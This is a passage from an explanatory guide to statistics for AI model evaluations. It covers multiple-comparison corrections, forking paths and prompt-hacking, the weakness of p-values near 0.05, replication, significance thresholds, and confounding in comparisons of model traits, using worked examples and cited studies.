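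Shuffling keeps each answer's four scores together, so the shuffled data have the same correlations between scores as the real data. If the four traits are nearly identical, the largest of the 40 values will be about as large as the largest of ten, so the correction will be milder.

Swapping A with B tests whether the models differ at all. To test whether the gap varies by profession, the evaluators would keep each prompt's pair of answers together and shuffle the profession labels among the prompts.

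Arawjo compared ten corrections, as well as no correction, in simulated evaluations. With 30 or more prompts, the results favored Romano–Wolf, a resampling method that also uses the largest result and then proceeds in steps, as Holm does. Romano–Wolf can fail when there are few prompts or almost all the answers are the same. With 10 prompts drawn from real yes-or-no test results, its family-wise error rate was 7.8% instead of the intended 5%.

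For smaller samples, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a version of Holm's that rules out logically impossible combinations. For example, if A and B differ, C can't be the same as both.

Romano–Wolf and Shaffer's procedure improve only slightly on Bonferroni. On simulated continuous scores, each detected true effects about 42% of the time, compared with 39% for Bonferroni. The number of tests in the family usually matters more than the choice among these methods.

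### Which tests belong in one family?

A workable rule is to include every test that could have led to the same kind of announcement. If the evaluators would have announced a finding that A defers more to lawyers, the test on lawyers belongs in the family. If they would also have announced a difference in flattery, or a difference between A and a third model, the family contains 120 tests.

Tests with different purposes can be corrected as separate families. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) corrected 16 main results together, one for each combination of two software backends, two models and four datasets. It put 24 robustness checks in their own family because they were further tests of a claim already covered by the main results.

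Researchers can also correct for multiple testing within each model. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, applied Benjamini–Hochberg separately to each model's tests. This suits claims about one model at a time. But if evaluators correct within each of ten models and then report whichever model shows an effect, their chance of a false positive is about 40% when no effects are real.

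No formula determines which tests belong to the same family, so evaluators can choose the grouping that gives the results they want. They could treat every test as its own family and make no correction for multiple testing. Readers can rule out that the families were chosen to suit the results only if the evaluators fixed them before seeing those results, for example by preregistering them.

### What correction does to a ranking

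Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The models were chosen for their similar scores, which ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction.

A single test of whether all six models were equally accurate gave p = 0.0005, which is strong evidence that some differ but doesn't identify which. Mandujano Reyes recommends running an overall test like this before making corrected comparisons between pairs.

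*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) similarly reanalyzed published scores for nine models on MMLU, an older test with 14,042 questions. Because readers may compare any two models in a ranking, it applied the Holm correction to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

The published scores imply uncorrected p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 for those three gaps, so each would have been statistically significant if tested alone. After correction, all three had a p-value of 0.065. Holm's method multiplies the last three p-values, from smallest to largest, by 3, 2 and 1, then raises any corrected value that is smaller than the one before it to match. Identical corrected p-values therefore don't mean the evidence for the three gaps is equally strong.

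Chandrahas had only overall scores and so couldn't pair the models' answers by question. Pairing would probably have made the tests more sensitive, and some of the three gaps might then have been significant.

Correction also makes real differences harder to detect. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a workplace survey in the role of 100 real employees. For one comparison between two models, the smallest effect they could detect with 80% power was 0.28 standard deviations. Correcting across all 666 pairs of models raised it to 0.48.

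For a paired comparison, the smallest detectable effect is (z + 0.84)/√n, where z is the value needed for significance. With 100 respondents and a threshold of 0.05, this is (1.96 + 0.84)/10 = 0.28. Dividing 0.05 by 666 lowers the threshold to 0.000075 and raises z to 3.96, so the smallest detectable effect rises to 0.48. The same reasoning gives the increase for the doctor group, which has 20 separate prompts per model.

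| Tests in the family | Bonferroni threshold | Smallest detectable gap | Prompts needed to detect the original gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 44 points | 20 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 58 points | 34 |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 64 points | 42 |
| 120 | 0.00042 | 69 points | 49 |
| 666 | 0.000075 | 76 points | 59 |

As the number of tests grows, the number of prompts needed in each group rises quickly at first and then slowly. Going from one test to 666 roughly triples it. Tripling the sample size is a serious expense for a clinical trial but often a modest one for an AI evaluation.

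### One reported test can stand for many

Corrections for multiple comparisons cover only the tests that evaluators know they ran. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that researchers can have a multiple-comparisons problem even if they ran only one test. It distinguishes four procedures, using *y* for the data, T for the test result and φ for choices such as which groups to compare and which data to exclude.

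1. The researchers run the only test that fits the problem, T(y).
2. They choose one of several possible tests before seeing the data, T(y; φ).
3. They run one test but choose it in light of the data, T(y; φ(y)).
4. They run many tests and report the best, which is often called fishing or p-hacking.

Researchers accused of fishing often reply, truthfully, that they ran only one test. Gelman and Loken accept this, but argue that many of these researchers let the data influence which test they ran, while thinking they had chosen it in advance.

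Gelman and Loken's main example is an imaginary study of how Democrats and Republicans perform on a math test set in the context of either health care or the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researchers can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, they can explain that women are more sensitive to context. Either explanation would be reasonable and would require only one test. The general hypothesis that context matters corresponds to many specific statistical hypotheses, and the data determine which one the researchers test.

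A p-value depends on the tests researchers would have run on data they never saw, because it describes what would happen if the study were repeated many times. Suppose evaluators expect model A to defer more to medical staff than model B does. They look at the gap between the models for doctors and for nurses, then test only the larger one at the 5% level. If the models behave alike and the two gaps are independent, the evaluators will get a false positive in almost 10% of repetitions, even though they run only one test each time.

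*Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) extends the point to decisions made before the analysis. Gelman and Loken give the example of a study that linked men's arm size and social class to their views on redistributing wealth. In the American sample, the interaction became significant only after the researchers dropped two survey items they considered unreliable from the scale of political views. Dropping them may have been sensible, but the researchers might not have looked for unreliable items if the full scale had given a significant result.

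Gelman and Loken don't want researchers to stop exploring, and say they themselves often think of interactions only after seeing the data. They add that the problem is small when differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Few subgroup comparisons of AI models meet all three conditions.

*In one of life's horrible ironies* (Gelman, 2014) points out the contrast with an earlier paper that Gelman co-wrote, "Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons". The earlier paper's remedy was partial pooling, which makes fewer extreme gaps look remarkable. But pooling can only adjust for the groups in the analysis, not for comparisons that the evaluators would have made with different data.

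### The extra choices in language model evaluations

Evaluating a language model involves several more choices than running a psychology survey, including how to word the prompts, which model or person scores the answers, what temperature to use, and how to write the parser (the program that turns a text answer into a category). Five wordings, three scorers, two temperatures and two parsers give 60 ways to run the same evaluation. Their results would be highly correlated but could still disagree.

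In the doctor group, a few answers can change the result. Suppose two of A's 14 deferential answers say something like "You may well be right, but please check the dose." If the scorer counts both as deference, the gap is 35 points and p is about 0.02. If it counts neither, the gap is 25 points and p is about 0.10. Evaluators who read these answers after seeing both p-values would struggle to judge them impartially.

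Kosch and Feger (2025) use the term "prompt-hacking" for adjusting prompts until a model produces the desired output. In their opinion paper, *Prompt-Hacking*, they argue that researchers may do this without realizing it and urge them to record every prompt they try.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. It used 37 tasks in which social scientists sort texts into categories, such as classifying sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labeled the same texts, using at least five prompts per task and producing 13 million labels.

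The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

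| Source of labels | Wrong conclusions | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. GPT-4o's false-positive rate of 26% is about five times the nominal 5% and far above the 8% for random labels. Random mistakes mostly hide differences between groups, but a model can make more mistakes on one group than on another, which creates false differences.

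These error rates apply to researchers who pick a model and prompt without looking at the results. Someone who picked them to get a particular answer could reach false conclusions much more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Even with only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. For 68.3% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction.

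Baumann and colleagues kept the temperature at zero and varied only the model and the prompt, so a determined researcher would have even more options. On the other hand, they treated the results of tests on human labels as the truth, although those tests are also subject to chance. Some of the "wrong" conclusions near the 0.05 threshold occur only because two noisy tests fall on different sides of it.

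The models in the study are now old, and current ones probably label texts more accurately. But on one task, even labels with an accuracy score (weighted F1) of 96% led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Arawjo found a similar problem in simulations of language models as scorers. For most measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk of false positives was highest when the scorer's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent scorer adds little random noise, so even a small bias can become statistically significant.

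A biased scorer can give the same false difference in every repetition, so corrections for multiple tests can't remove this kind of error. Human labels help more. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without adjusting for the model's errors. But with so few labels, researchers will miss many real differences.

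### Does correction hide real risks?

All of these corrections reduce false positives by accepting more false negatives, which is a poor choice if the test is meant to detect a danger. Correcting for more tests can also penalize thorough auditors. A gap with p = 0.004 is significant after Bonferroni correction across ten professions, but not if the auditor adds 40 more tests. A company could therefore hide an unwelcome result by adding unimportant tests.

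This objection was central to a 2024 dispute over whether GPT-4 could help people create biological weapons. For OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students looked for information about five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Graders scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation, and the researchers recorded the time taken and how hard participants found each task.

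With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. After a Bonferroni correction, no difference was significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake. He wrote that it was designed for researchers who search through many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study had an obvious one, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He called for a larger follow-up with experts, using a single preregistered test and no correction. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also noted that the result would have been significant without the correction.

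Five measures, five tasks and two groups of people make 50 comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all of them, a p-value had to be 0.001 or less to count as significant. With 25 people in each arm, that threshold would raise the smallest effect detectable with 80% power from about 0.7 standard deviations to 1.1.

Marcus is right that a single main test, chosen in advance, needs no correction. But OpenAI's report doesn't say that the company chose total accuracy as the main measure before seeing the data. Completeness would have been a reasonable choice too, and experts with GPT-4 scored 0.82 points higher on it.

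Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and he compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent. He also noted that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, against one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

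OpenAI's test of GPT-4 was too weak to be reassuring, with or without the correction. GPT-4 is long obsolete, and researchers have since run larger trials with newer models, but the statistical lesson still applies. OpenAI wrote that missing a real risk may be far worse than raising a false alarm, and that evaluators need statistical methods that reflect this.

Evaluators who worry about missing a risk can choose one main test in advance and leave it uncorrected, accept a higher false-positive rate when testing for dangerous behavior, or report the size of each effect with its interval. When the subject is a model rather than a person, they can also test twice. If no differences are real, 120 uncorrected tests will produce about six false positives on average. Evaluators can then write new prompts for only the comparisons that were significant and retest those, applying the Holm correction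 to this much smaller set. The chance that any false positive passes the second round is at most 5%. A real difference must also pass both rounds, so the second round needs enough prompts to be likely to detect it.

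## What does a p-value just below 0.05 establish?

Even when evaluators plan one comparison and run one test, the p-value can be so close to 0.05 that whether the result is significant depends on which test they chose. For the doctor prompts, for example, the p-value of about 0.02 for the 35-point gap comes from a z-test that estimates each model's chance error from its own rate, and other defensible tests give different results.

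| Test of 14 out of 20 against 7 out of 20 | p-value |
|---|---|
| z-test, separate rates | 0.018 |
| z-test, pooled rate | 0.027 |
| Paired exact test, if the models disagreed on 9 prompts | 0.039 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.056 |
| Paired exact test, if the models disagreed on 15 prompts | 0.118 |

In the pooled z-test, the evaluators assume that A and B share one rate, as they would if there were no difference, and estimate it from all the answers (21 of 40, or 52.5%). Pooling raises the standard error from 14.8 to 15.8 points.

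Fisher's exact test counts the possible ways to split the answers instead of approximating with a bell curve. Given that 21 of the 40 answers are deferential, a random shuffle would give A at least 14 of them 2.8% of the time, and B at least 14 equally often, so p is 0.056. Because answers come in whole numbers, the p-value jumps from 0.056 to 0.010 at the next most extreme split, 15 to 6. With these totals, a test at the 5% level therefore produces false positives only about 1% of the time.

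Both of these tests treat the 40 answers as independent, but A and B answered the same 20 prompts, so a paired test fits better. The paired exact test uses only the prompts on which the models disagreed. If the models have the same tendency to defer, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. Suppose they disagreed on nine prompts, with A deferring on eight and B on one. The chance of a split at least that uneven is 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or 0.039. If they disagreed on 15 prompts, split 11 to 4, the same calculation gives 0.118. The totals of 14 and 7 could come from anywhere between 7 disagreements (p = 0.016) and 19 (p = 0.167).

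A single answer can also change the result. If the scorer had marked one of A's 14 deferential answers as not deferential, the pooled z-test would give a p-value of 0.058. In the paired test, a split of 7 to 1 instead of 8 to 1 gives 0.070. Evaluators who had predicted that A would defer more could defend a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in that direction and reduces Fisher's p-value from 0.056 to 0.028.

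McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) use this kind of disagreement in *Abandon Statistical Significance* to argue against treating 0.05 as an objective standard. Evaluators can remove some of the arbitrariness by choosing the paired test before they see the answers, but a result from 20 prompts will still be just as sensitive to a single answer.

### Why p is not the chance that the finding is false

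A p-value of 0.039 doesn't mean there is a 3.9% chance that the models are really the same, but even people who teach statistics make this kind of mistake. McShane and colleagues describe a survey in which psychologists and their students were shown a result with p = 0.01 and six false statements about it, and had to judge whether each was true. All 44 students and 24 of the 30 professors and lecturers who taught statistics got at least one wrong.

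The probability that a finding is false also depends on how often such differences exist and how well the test detects them. Suppose evaluators make 1,000 comparisons and the models really differ in 100 of them. With 80% power, they detect 80 of the real differences. The other 900 comparisons produce about 45 false positives, so 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are false. With 20 prompts per model and true gaps of 20 points, power is only 24%, and about 65% of the significant results are false.

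Those figures cover all results with p below 0.05, including very small p-values. Results just under 0.05 are less reliable than the rest. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, illustrate this with a simulated series of drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. The share of these drugs could be as low as 5% among all trials with p below 0.05, but it is at least 23%, and typically close to 50%, among trials with p close to 0.05.

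This is because real effects don't produce many p-values just under 0.05. If there is no difference, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 1% fall between 0.04 and 0.05. The table shows how often p-values would fall in that range in the doctor group, using the bell-curve approximation and a standard error of 16 points.

| True gap | Chance of a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
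| 8 points | 1.4% |
| 16 points | 2.3% |
| 32 points | 3.7% |
| 64 points | 0.5% |

If two subgroups have no true difference, a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 occurs about 1% of the time. A small true difference raises that chance only slightly, and a very large one usually produces a much smaller p-value. The chance never exceeds about 3.7%, whatever the size of the difference, so a p-value in this range is at most about 3.7 times as likely with a true difference as without one.

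### The 2.5-to-1 bound

Evaluators rarely know in advance how large a real gap would be, so they can't assume the size that best fits the data. Sellke and colleagues give a tighter limit for the more usual case where small effects are at least as plausible as large ones.

One way to derive it is to describe the p-values that real differences produce by the curve

f(p) = k × p^(k − 1)

where *k* is between 0 and 1. When k is 1, the curve is flat, as it is when there is no difference. Smaller values of k put more of the p-values near zero. Since the curve for no difference has a height of 1 everywhere, f(p) is also the ratio by which a given p-value favors a real difference, known as the **Bayes factor**. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero shows that the ratio is largest when k = 1/ln(1/p). Putting that back into the formula gives

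largest Bayes factor = 1 / (e × p × ln(1/p))

for p below 1/e, or about 0.37. At p = 0.05, this is 1/(2.718 × 0.05 × 3.00), or about 2.5. A p-value of 0.05 therefore favors a real difference by at most about 2.5 to 1.

To apply the bound, evaluators multiply it by their odds before the test. If they thought there was a 10% chance that A and B really differed with doctors, those odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 2.5 gives odds of about 0.27 to 1, or a probability of 21%.

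| p-value | Largest Bayes factor | Highest probability, starting from 10% | Highest probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 21% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 47% | 89% |
| 0.005 | 13.9 | 61% | 93% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 86% | 98% |

*Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026) disputes this way of judging a p-value, because significance tests are meant to control how often researchers make errors, not to estimate the probability of a hypothesis. It argues that p-values seem to exaggerate the evidence only because the Bayesian calculation assigns a large prior probability to a difference of exactly zero. Without that assumption, the disagreement largely disappears. If every gap, positive or negative, were equally plausible beforehand, a two-sided p of 0.05 would mean a 97.5% probability that the true gap is in the observed direction.

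Two different language models probably differ at least slightly on everything, so a true difference of exactly zero is an odd hypothesis. However, Sellke and colleagues note that the results barely change if "no difference" means a true effect within about a quarter of a standard error of zero. In the doctor group, that range extends 4 points either side of zero, a gap too small for most customers to care about. Treating every gap as equally plausible is also as hard to defend here as it was for the unpooled estimates.

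The bound also depends on a two-sided test. If the evaluators had correctly predicted both the direction and the exact size of the gap, a result 1.96 standard errors from zero would favor their prediction over no gap by about 6.8 to 1. That would raise a prior probability of 10% to only 43%.

### How results near 0.05 have held up

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 attempts to repeat psychology studies published in three journals in 2008. The teams used the original materials where they could and registered their plans in advance. Their studies had an average power of 92% to detect an effect of the original size. Of the 97 original results presented as positive, 35 were significant in the same direction when repeated.

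| Original p-value | Replicated | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.04 | 2 of 11 | 18% | 5% to 48% |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 6 of 23 | 26% | 13% to 46% |
| 0.001 to 0.02 | 6 of 31 | 19% | 9% to 36% |
| Below 0.001 | 20 of 32 | 63% | 45% to 77% |

The top row includes four results slightly above 0.05 that the original researchers had interpreted as positive. The third row starts with the 63 results below 0.02, of which 26 replicated, and removes those below 0.001. It suggests that reliability didn't improve steadily as p fell. Results with very small p-values replicated more often, and the rest replicated at similarly low rates, though the groups are too small to rule out a gradual trend. Interactions also replicated less often (8 of 37) than simpler effects (23 of 49).

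These studies aren't AI evaluations, and a failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. Some of the failures near 0.05 may also have occurred because researchers tried several analyses until one was significant. But a result at 0.05 is hard to repeat even without such searching. If the true effect is exactly as large as the observed one, a second study of the same size has only a 50% chance of being significant, because its estimate is as likely to be smaller as larger. Significant results from small groups also tend to overestimate the true effect. If the true gap with doctors equals the partially pooled estimate of 16 points, another 20 prompts would give a significant result about 17% of the time.

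More recent research is also discouraging. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and succeeded for 55% of them. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

### Should the threshold change?

*Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017), a paper by 72 researchers, proposed lowering the threshold for new discoveries to 0.005 and calling results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". By the paper's calculations, a p-value of 0.005 favors a real effect by between 14 and 26 to 1. If one tested hypothesis is true for every ten that are false, at least a third of results significant at 0.05 are false positives, however powerful the tests. At 0.005, the minimum is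 5%. Keeping 80% power at the lower threshold requires samples about 70% larger, which means 34 prompts instead of 20 for the doctor group.

Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues agree in *Justify your alpha* (2018) that a single p-value near 0.05 is never strong evidence, but they doubt that the threshold is the main problem. In the psychology project, only 49% of results with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. The difference may come partly from researchers who adjusted their analyses to get just under 0.05, and who would presumably aim for 0.005 if that became the threshold. A lower threshold would also require larger original studies, which would leave less money for replications. That last argument is weaker for an AI evaluation that needs only 14 more prompts.

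Lakens and colleagues recommend that researchers choose a threshold for each study and justify it before collecting data, based on how harmful each kind of error would be. A developer deciding whether to look more closely at possible deference to doctors might accept a threshold of 0.20, since a false alarm would waste only a day's work. The same developer should require much stronger evidence before announcing that a competitor's model is unsafe in hospitals. Mayo (2019) also wants researchers to balance the two error rates according to context, and to report the exact p-value.

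The best argument for a common threshold is that readers need one. Benjamin and colleagues accept that the ideal threshold varies with the research question, but say that people who use research benefit from a consistent benchmark within a field. If ten model evaluations each used a different threshold, a reader comparing them would have to judge the justification for each, including some written by companies with an interest in the result.

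McShane and colleagues want to drop thresholds. They would report the p-value as a continuous measure and weigh it with earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the data, and the benefits and drawbacks of acting. For the doctor claim, they could accept a report of weak evidence for an interesting gap, whether p was 0.039 or 0.118. Ioannidis (2019) objects that, without rules set in advance, most studies leave researchers enough freedom to manipulate the data and their interpretation, and that science needs some filter against noise. For example, an evaluator who wants A to look bad could find a reason to call the gap interesting even at p = 0.118.

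Ioannidis's objection is strong, but it supports fixing a rule in advance more than it supports any particular threshold. Evaluators of AI models can keep most of the protection of a fixed rule, without using 0.05 for every purpose, if they choose and record a threshold before the test and report the exact p-value. A single p-value of 0.039 from 20 prompts is not strong evidence under any of the proposals.

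### Running the test again on new prompts

Evaluators who want to know whether model A really defers to doctors more than model B does can write new doctor prompts and rerun the test, often within a day. In psychology, repeating 100 studies took 270 contributors about three years.

The researchers should first write down the test, the threshold, the direction they expect and the number of prompts, then run the test once. To have 80% power for a true gap of 16 points, they need about 150 new prompts if the two models' scores are uncorrelated, and about half as many if the correlation is 0.5. Because they chose the doctor comparison before writing the new prompts, they don't have to correct for the professions they looked at the first time.

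A second result is much more informative than the first. The new test has a 2.5% chance of being significant in the predicted direction if there is no true gap, and an 80% chance if the true gap is 16 points. Success is therefore 32 times as likely with a 16-point gap as with no gap. If the first result raised the probability of such a gap from 10% to 21%, success in the second test would raise it to about 90%, and failure would lower it to about 5%.

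The evaluators should report results from the new prompts separately instead of just adding them to the old ones. They are retesting doctors because the first gap was large, so the old data are biased upward. The psychology project had the same problem, where 36% of the replications were significant on their own, but 68% of the effects were significant after the Open Science Collaboration combined the original and new data.

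Rerunning the 20 old prompts would take even less work, but any part of the gap caused by the choice of prompts would reappear. Suppose the models don't differ with doctors in general, and half of the chance variance in the gap comes from which prompts the evaluators happened to write. Then, on average, 17.5 points of the observed 35-point gap come from those prompts and will reappear in every rerun. About one rerun in six would be significant again in the same direction, compared with one in 40 for a test of equal size on new prompts. At temperature zero, the models would repeat most of their answers and the gap would stay close to 35 points.

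New prompts can also share flaws with the old ones. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may have the same faulty measure or confounding factor, so a misinterpreted result can still replicate. It helps to have someone else write the new prompts from the definition of the group, without seeing the old ones.

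## When does adjusting for another variable help, and when does it mislead?

Even if a second set of doctor prompts also gives a 35-point gap, the cause may be the medical topic rather than the doctors. People who write prompts for a doctor tend to make them medical, and the two models might differ on medical questions no matter who asks them.

The figures in the running example fit that explanation if all 20 doctor prompts are medical, and so are 20 of the other 180.

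| Prompt group | Prompts | Extra deferential answers from A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, medical | 20 | 7 | 35 points |
| Other users, medical | 20 | 7 | 35 points |
| Other users, not medical | 160 | 2 | 1 point |

The last two rows add up to 9 extra answers in 180, the same 5-point gap as before. The interaction is 30 points if the evaluators compare doctors with everyone else, but zero if they compare medical prompts only with other medical prompts. Adjusting for a variable, or controlling for it, means comparing only prompts that are alike in that respect. The variable is called a covariate, and regression can adjust for several covariates at once by making assumptions about how they combine.

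Adjusting for topic makes the estimate of the interaction less precise, because only 20 of the other 180 prompts are comparable with the doctor prompts. The standard error rises from about 16 points to 21, and the 95% interval runs from −41 to 41. Topic could explain the interaction, but the adjusted estimate is too imprecise to establish that it does.

The 35-point gap doesn't change, because A and B answered the same 20 doctor prompts. Neither got more medical questions than the other.

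### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Adjusting for a covariate can remove an error or add one, depending on why the covariate is related to what the evaluators are comparing.

A **confounder** is a variable that affects the trait score and differs between the groups for some reason other than the feature the evaluators are studying. Topic is a confounder in the example above because the evaluators happened to write medical prompts for the doctors. Adjusting for topic brings the estimate closer to the truth.

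A **mediator** is a variable through which part of the difference between models arises. If model A's developer trained it to answer briefly, and brief answers leave no room to point out a user's mistake, then short answers are part of why A defers to users. Comparing only answers of equal length removes that part of the difference, so A looks less deferential than it is in actual use.

A **collider** is a variable that two others both affect, and adjusting for it can create a relationship between them. For example, a model might get a question right by reasoning well or by reproducing an answer from its training data. Suppose each happens independently on half of 100 questions, and the model is right exactly when at least one happens. It then gets 75 questions right. It had a memorized answer for 25 of the 50 it reasoned well on, and for all of the other 25. Among correct answers, good reasoning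 goes with less memorization, although the two are unrelated across all 100 questions.

Evaluators can't tell from the data alone which kind of covariate they have. A confounder and a mediator can produce exactly the same correlations, and researchers use the same statistical test for both, as Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*. The evaluators have to know where the prompts came from. If they had collected the 20 prompts from real doctors, the medical topics would be a result of who was asking. A hospital that wants to know how A treats its doctors' messages should then not adjust for topic.

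### Lower on every topic, higher overall

Confounding is most serious when two models answer different prompts, as they do in real use. For example, a company might measure sycophancy in 1,000 conversations with each of two models, C and D, when people mostly ask C about relationships and D about code.

| Topic | C is sycophantic | D is sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 200 of 800 (25%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
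| Coding | 10 of 200 (5%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| Overall | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 124 of 1,000 (12%) |

C is less sycophantic than D on both topics but more sycophantic overall. This is **Simpson's paradox**, in which a relationship reverses or disappears when analysts split the data into groups. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which tests whether language models notice such pitfalls, includes an example in which a drug seems to help patients overall but harms them in every age group.

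The company can fix the comparison by giving the topics the same weights for both models. With half the weight on each topic, C's rate is 15% and D's is 19%. But if C tends to turn conversations about code into ones about the user's marriage, then C partly determines the topic, and its unadjusted rate of 21% would be closer to what its users get.

When both models answer the same prompts, each subgroup has the same weight in both averages, so no reversal is possible, though an average can still hide a problem. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be fairer about one attribute, such as gender, makes it less fair about others. It found no harm overall, but splitting the results by context showed significant declines on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox. If the model answered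 the same questions before and after training, the effect is dilution rather than a reversal, because the questions with declines were too few to move the average.

### What a badly measured covariate leaves behind

To adjust for topic, the company needs a topic label for each conversation, and it will probably get those labels from a language model. The table shows how the comparison of C and D changes if some labels are wrong, at the same rate for both topics and both models.

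| Conversations with the wrong topic | C, adjusted | D, adjusted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 19.0% | −4.0 points |
| 5% | 16.6% | 17.2% | −0.6 points |
| 10% | 17.8% | 15.9% | +1.9 points |
| 20% | 19.4% | 14.1% | +5.3 points |
| No adjustment | 21.0% | 12.4% | +8.6 points |

If 10% of the topic labels were wrong, the company would still get the direction of the gap wrong after adjusting for topic. The conversations labeled as coding would include 80 about relationships for C but only 20 for D. More data wouldn't remove the false gap of 1.9 points, which would be about ten standard errors from zero with 100,000 conversations per model.

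*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days, to illustrate the problem. In a simulation of 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variance reflected the real temperature. The analysis with ratings found a false link in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

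Larger samples make these errors more common because they give the test more power to detect the confounding that remains. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases, with 300 observations and a reliability of 0.8 (good by the standards of psychology), the false-positive rate was 9%. With 30,000 observations it was 25%, even though the underlying correlations were half as strong. At a reliability of 0.4, the rates were 19% and 76%.

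Westfall and Yarkoni also found that a moderately reliable covariate can produce more false positives than a very unreliable one. Zoh and colleagues traced this to an assumption that the covariate and the variable of interest are equally unreliable. If the variable of interest has no measurement error, a less reliable covariate always leaves more confounding. Model comparisons usually meet this condition because evaluators know which model gave each answer, so more reliable topic labels are worth paying for.

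### Adjustment planned in advance

Evaluators can often prevent confounding instead of adjusting for it. They could take 200 requests and toss a coin to decide which ones come from a doctor. Any excess of medical topics among the doctor prompts would then be due to chance. Better still, they could use a fully crossed design, sending every request to both models with and without the doctor.

In a randomized design, adjusting for a covariate helps mainly by making the estimate more precise. If the covariate has a correlation of ρ with the trait score within each group, adjusting for it multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by about a quarter, as much as using a third more prompts would.

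In a crossed design, pairing the answers by prompt already gives most of that gain, and Mandujano Reyes extends pairing to comparisons of more than two models. For the average gap between two models, an ordinary linear adjustment for prompt length can change the standard error but not the estimate, so it can't be used to make the gap bigger.

A covariate is safe to adjust for in such designs only if the treatment can't influence it. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a language model's predictions of the outcomes as a covariate. The method is unbiased only if the predictions are independent of who got the treatment, and the paper considers whether the model might have seen the trials' results during training. In an evaluation, features of the prompt meet this condition when the evaluators fix them before assigning the cue, but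 features of the answer, such as its length or tone, don't because the cue can affect them.

### How an optional covariate makes people younger

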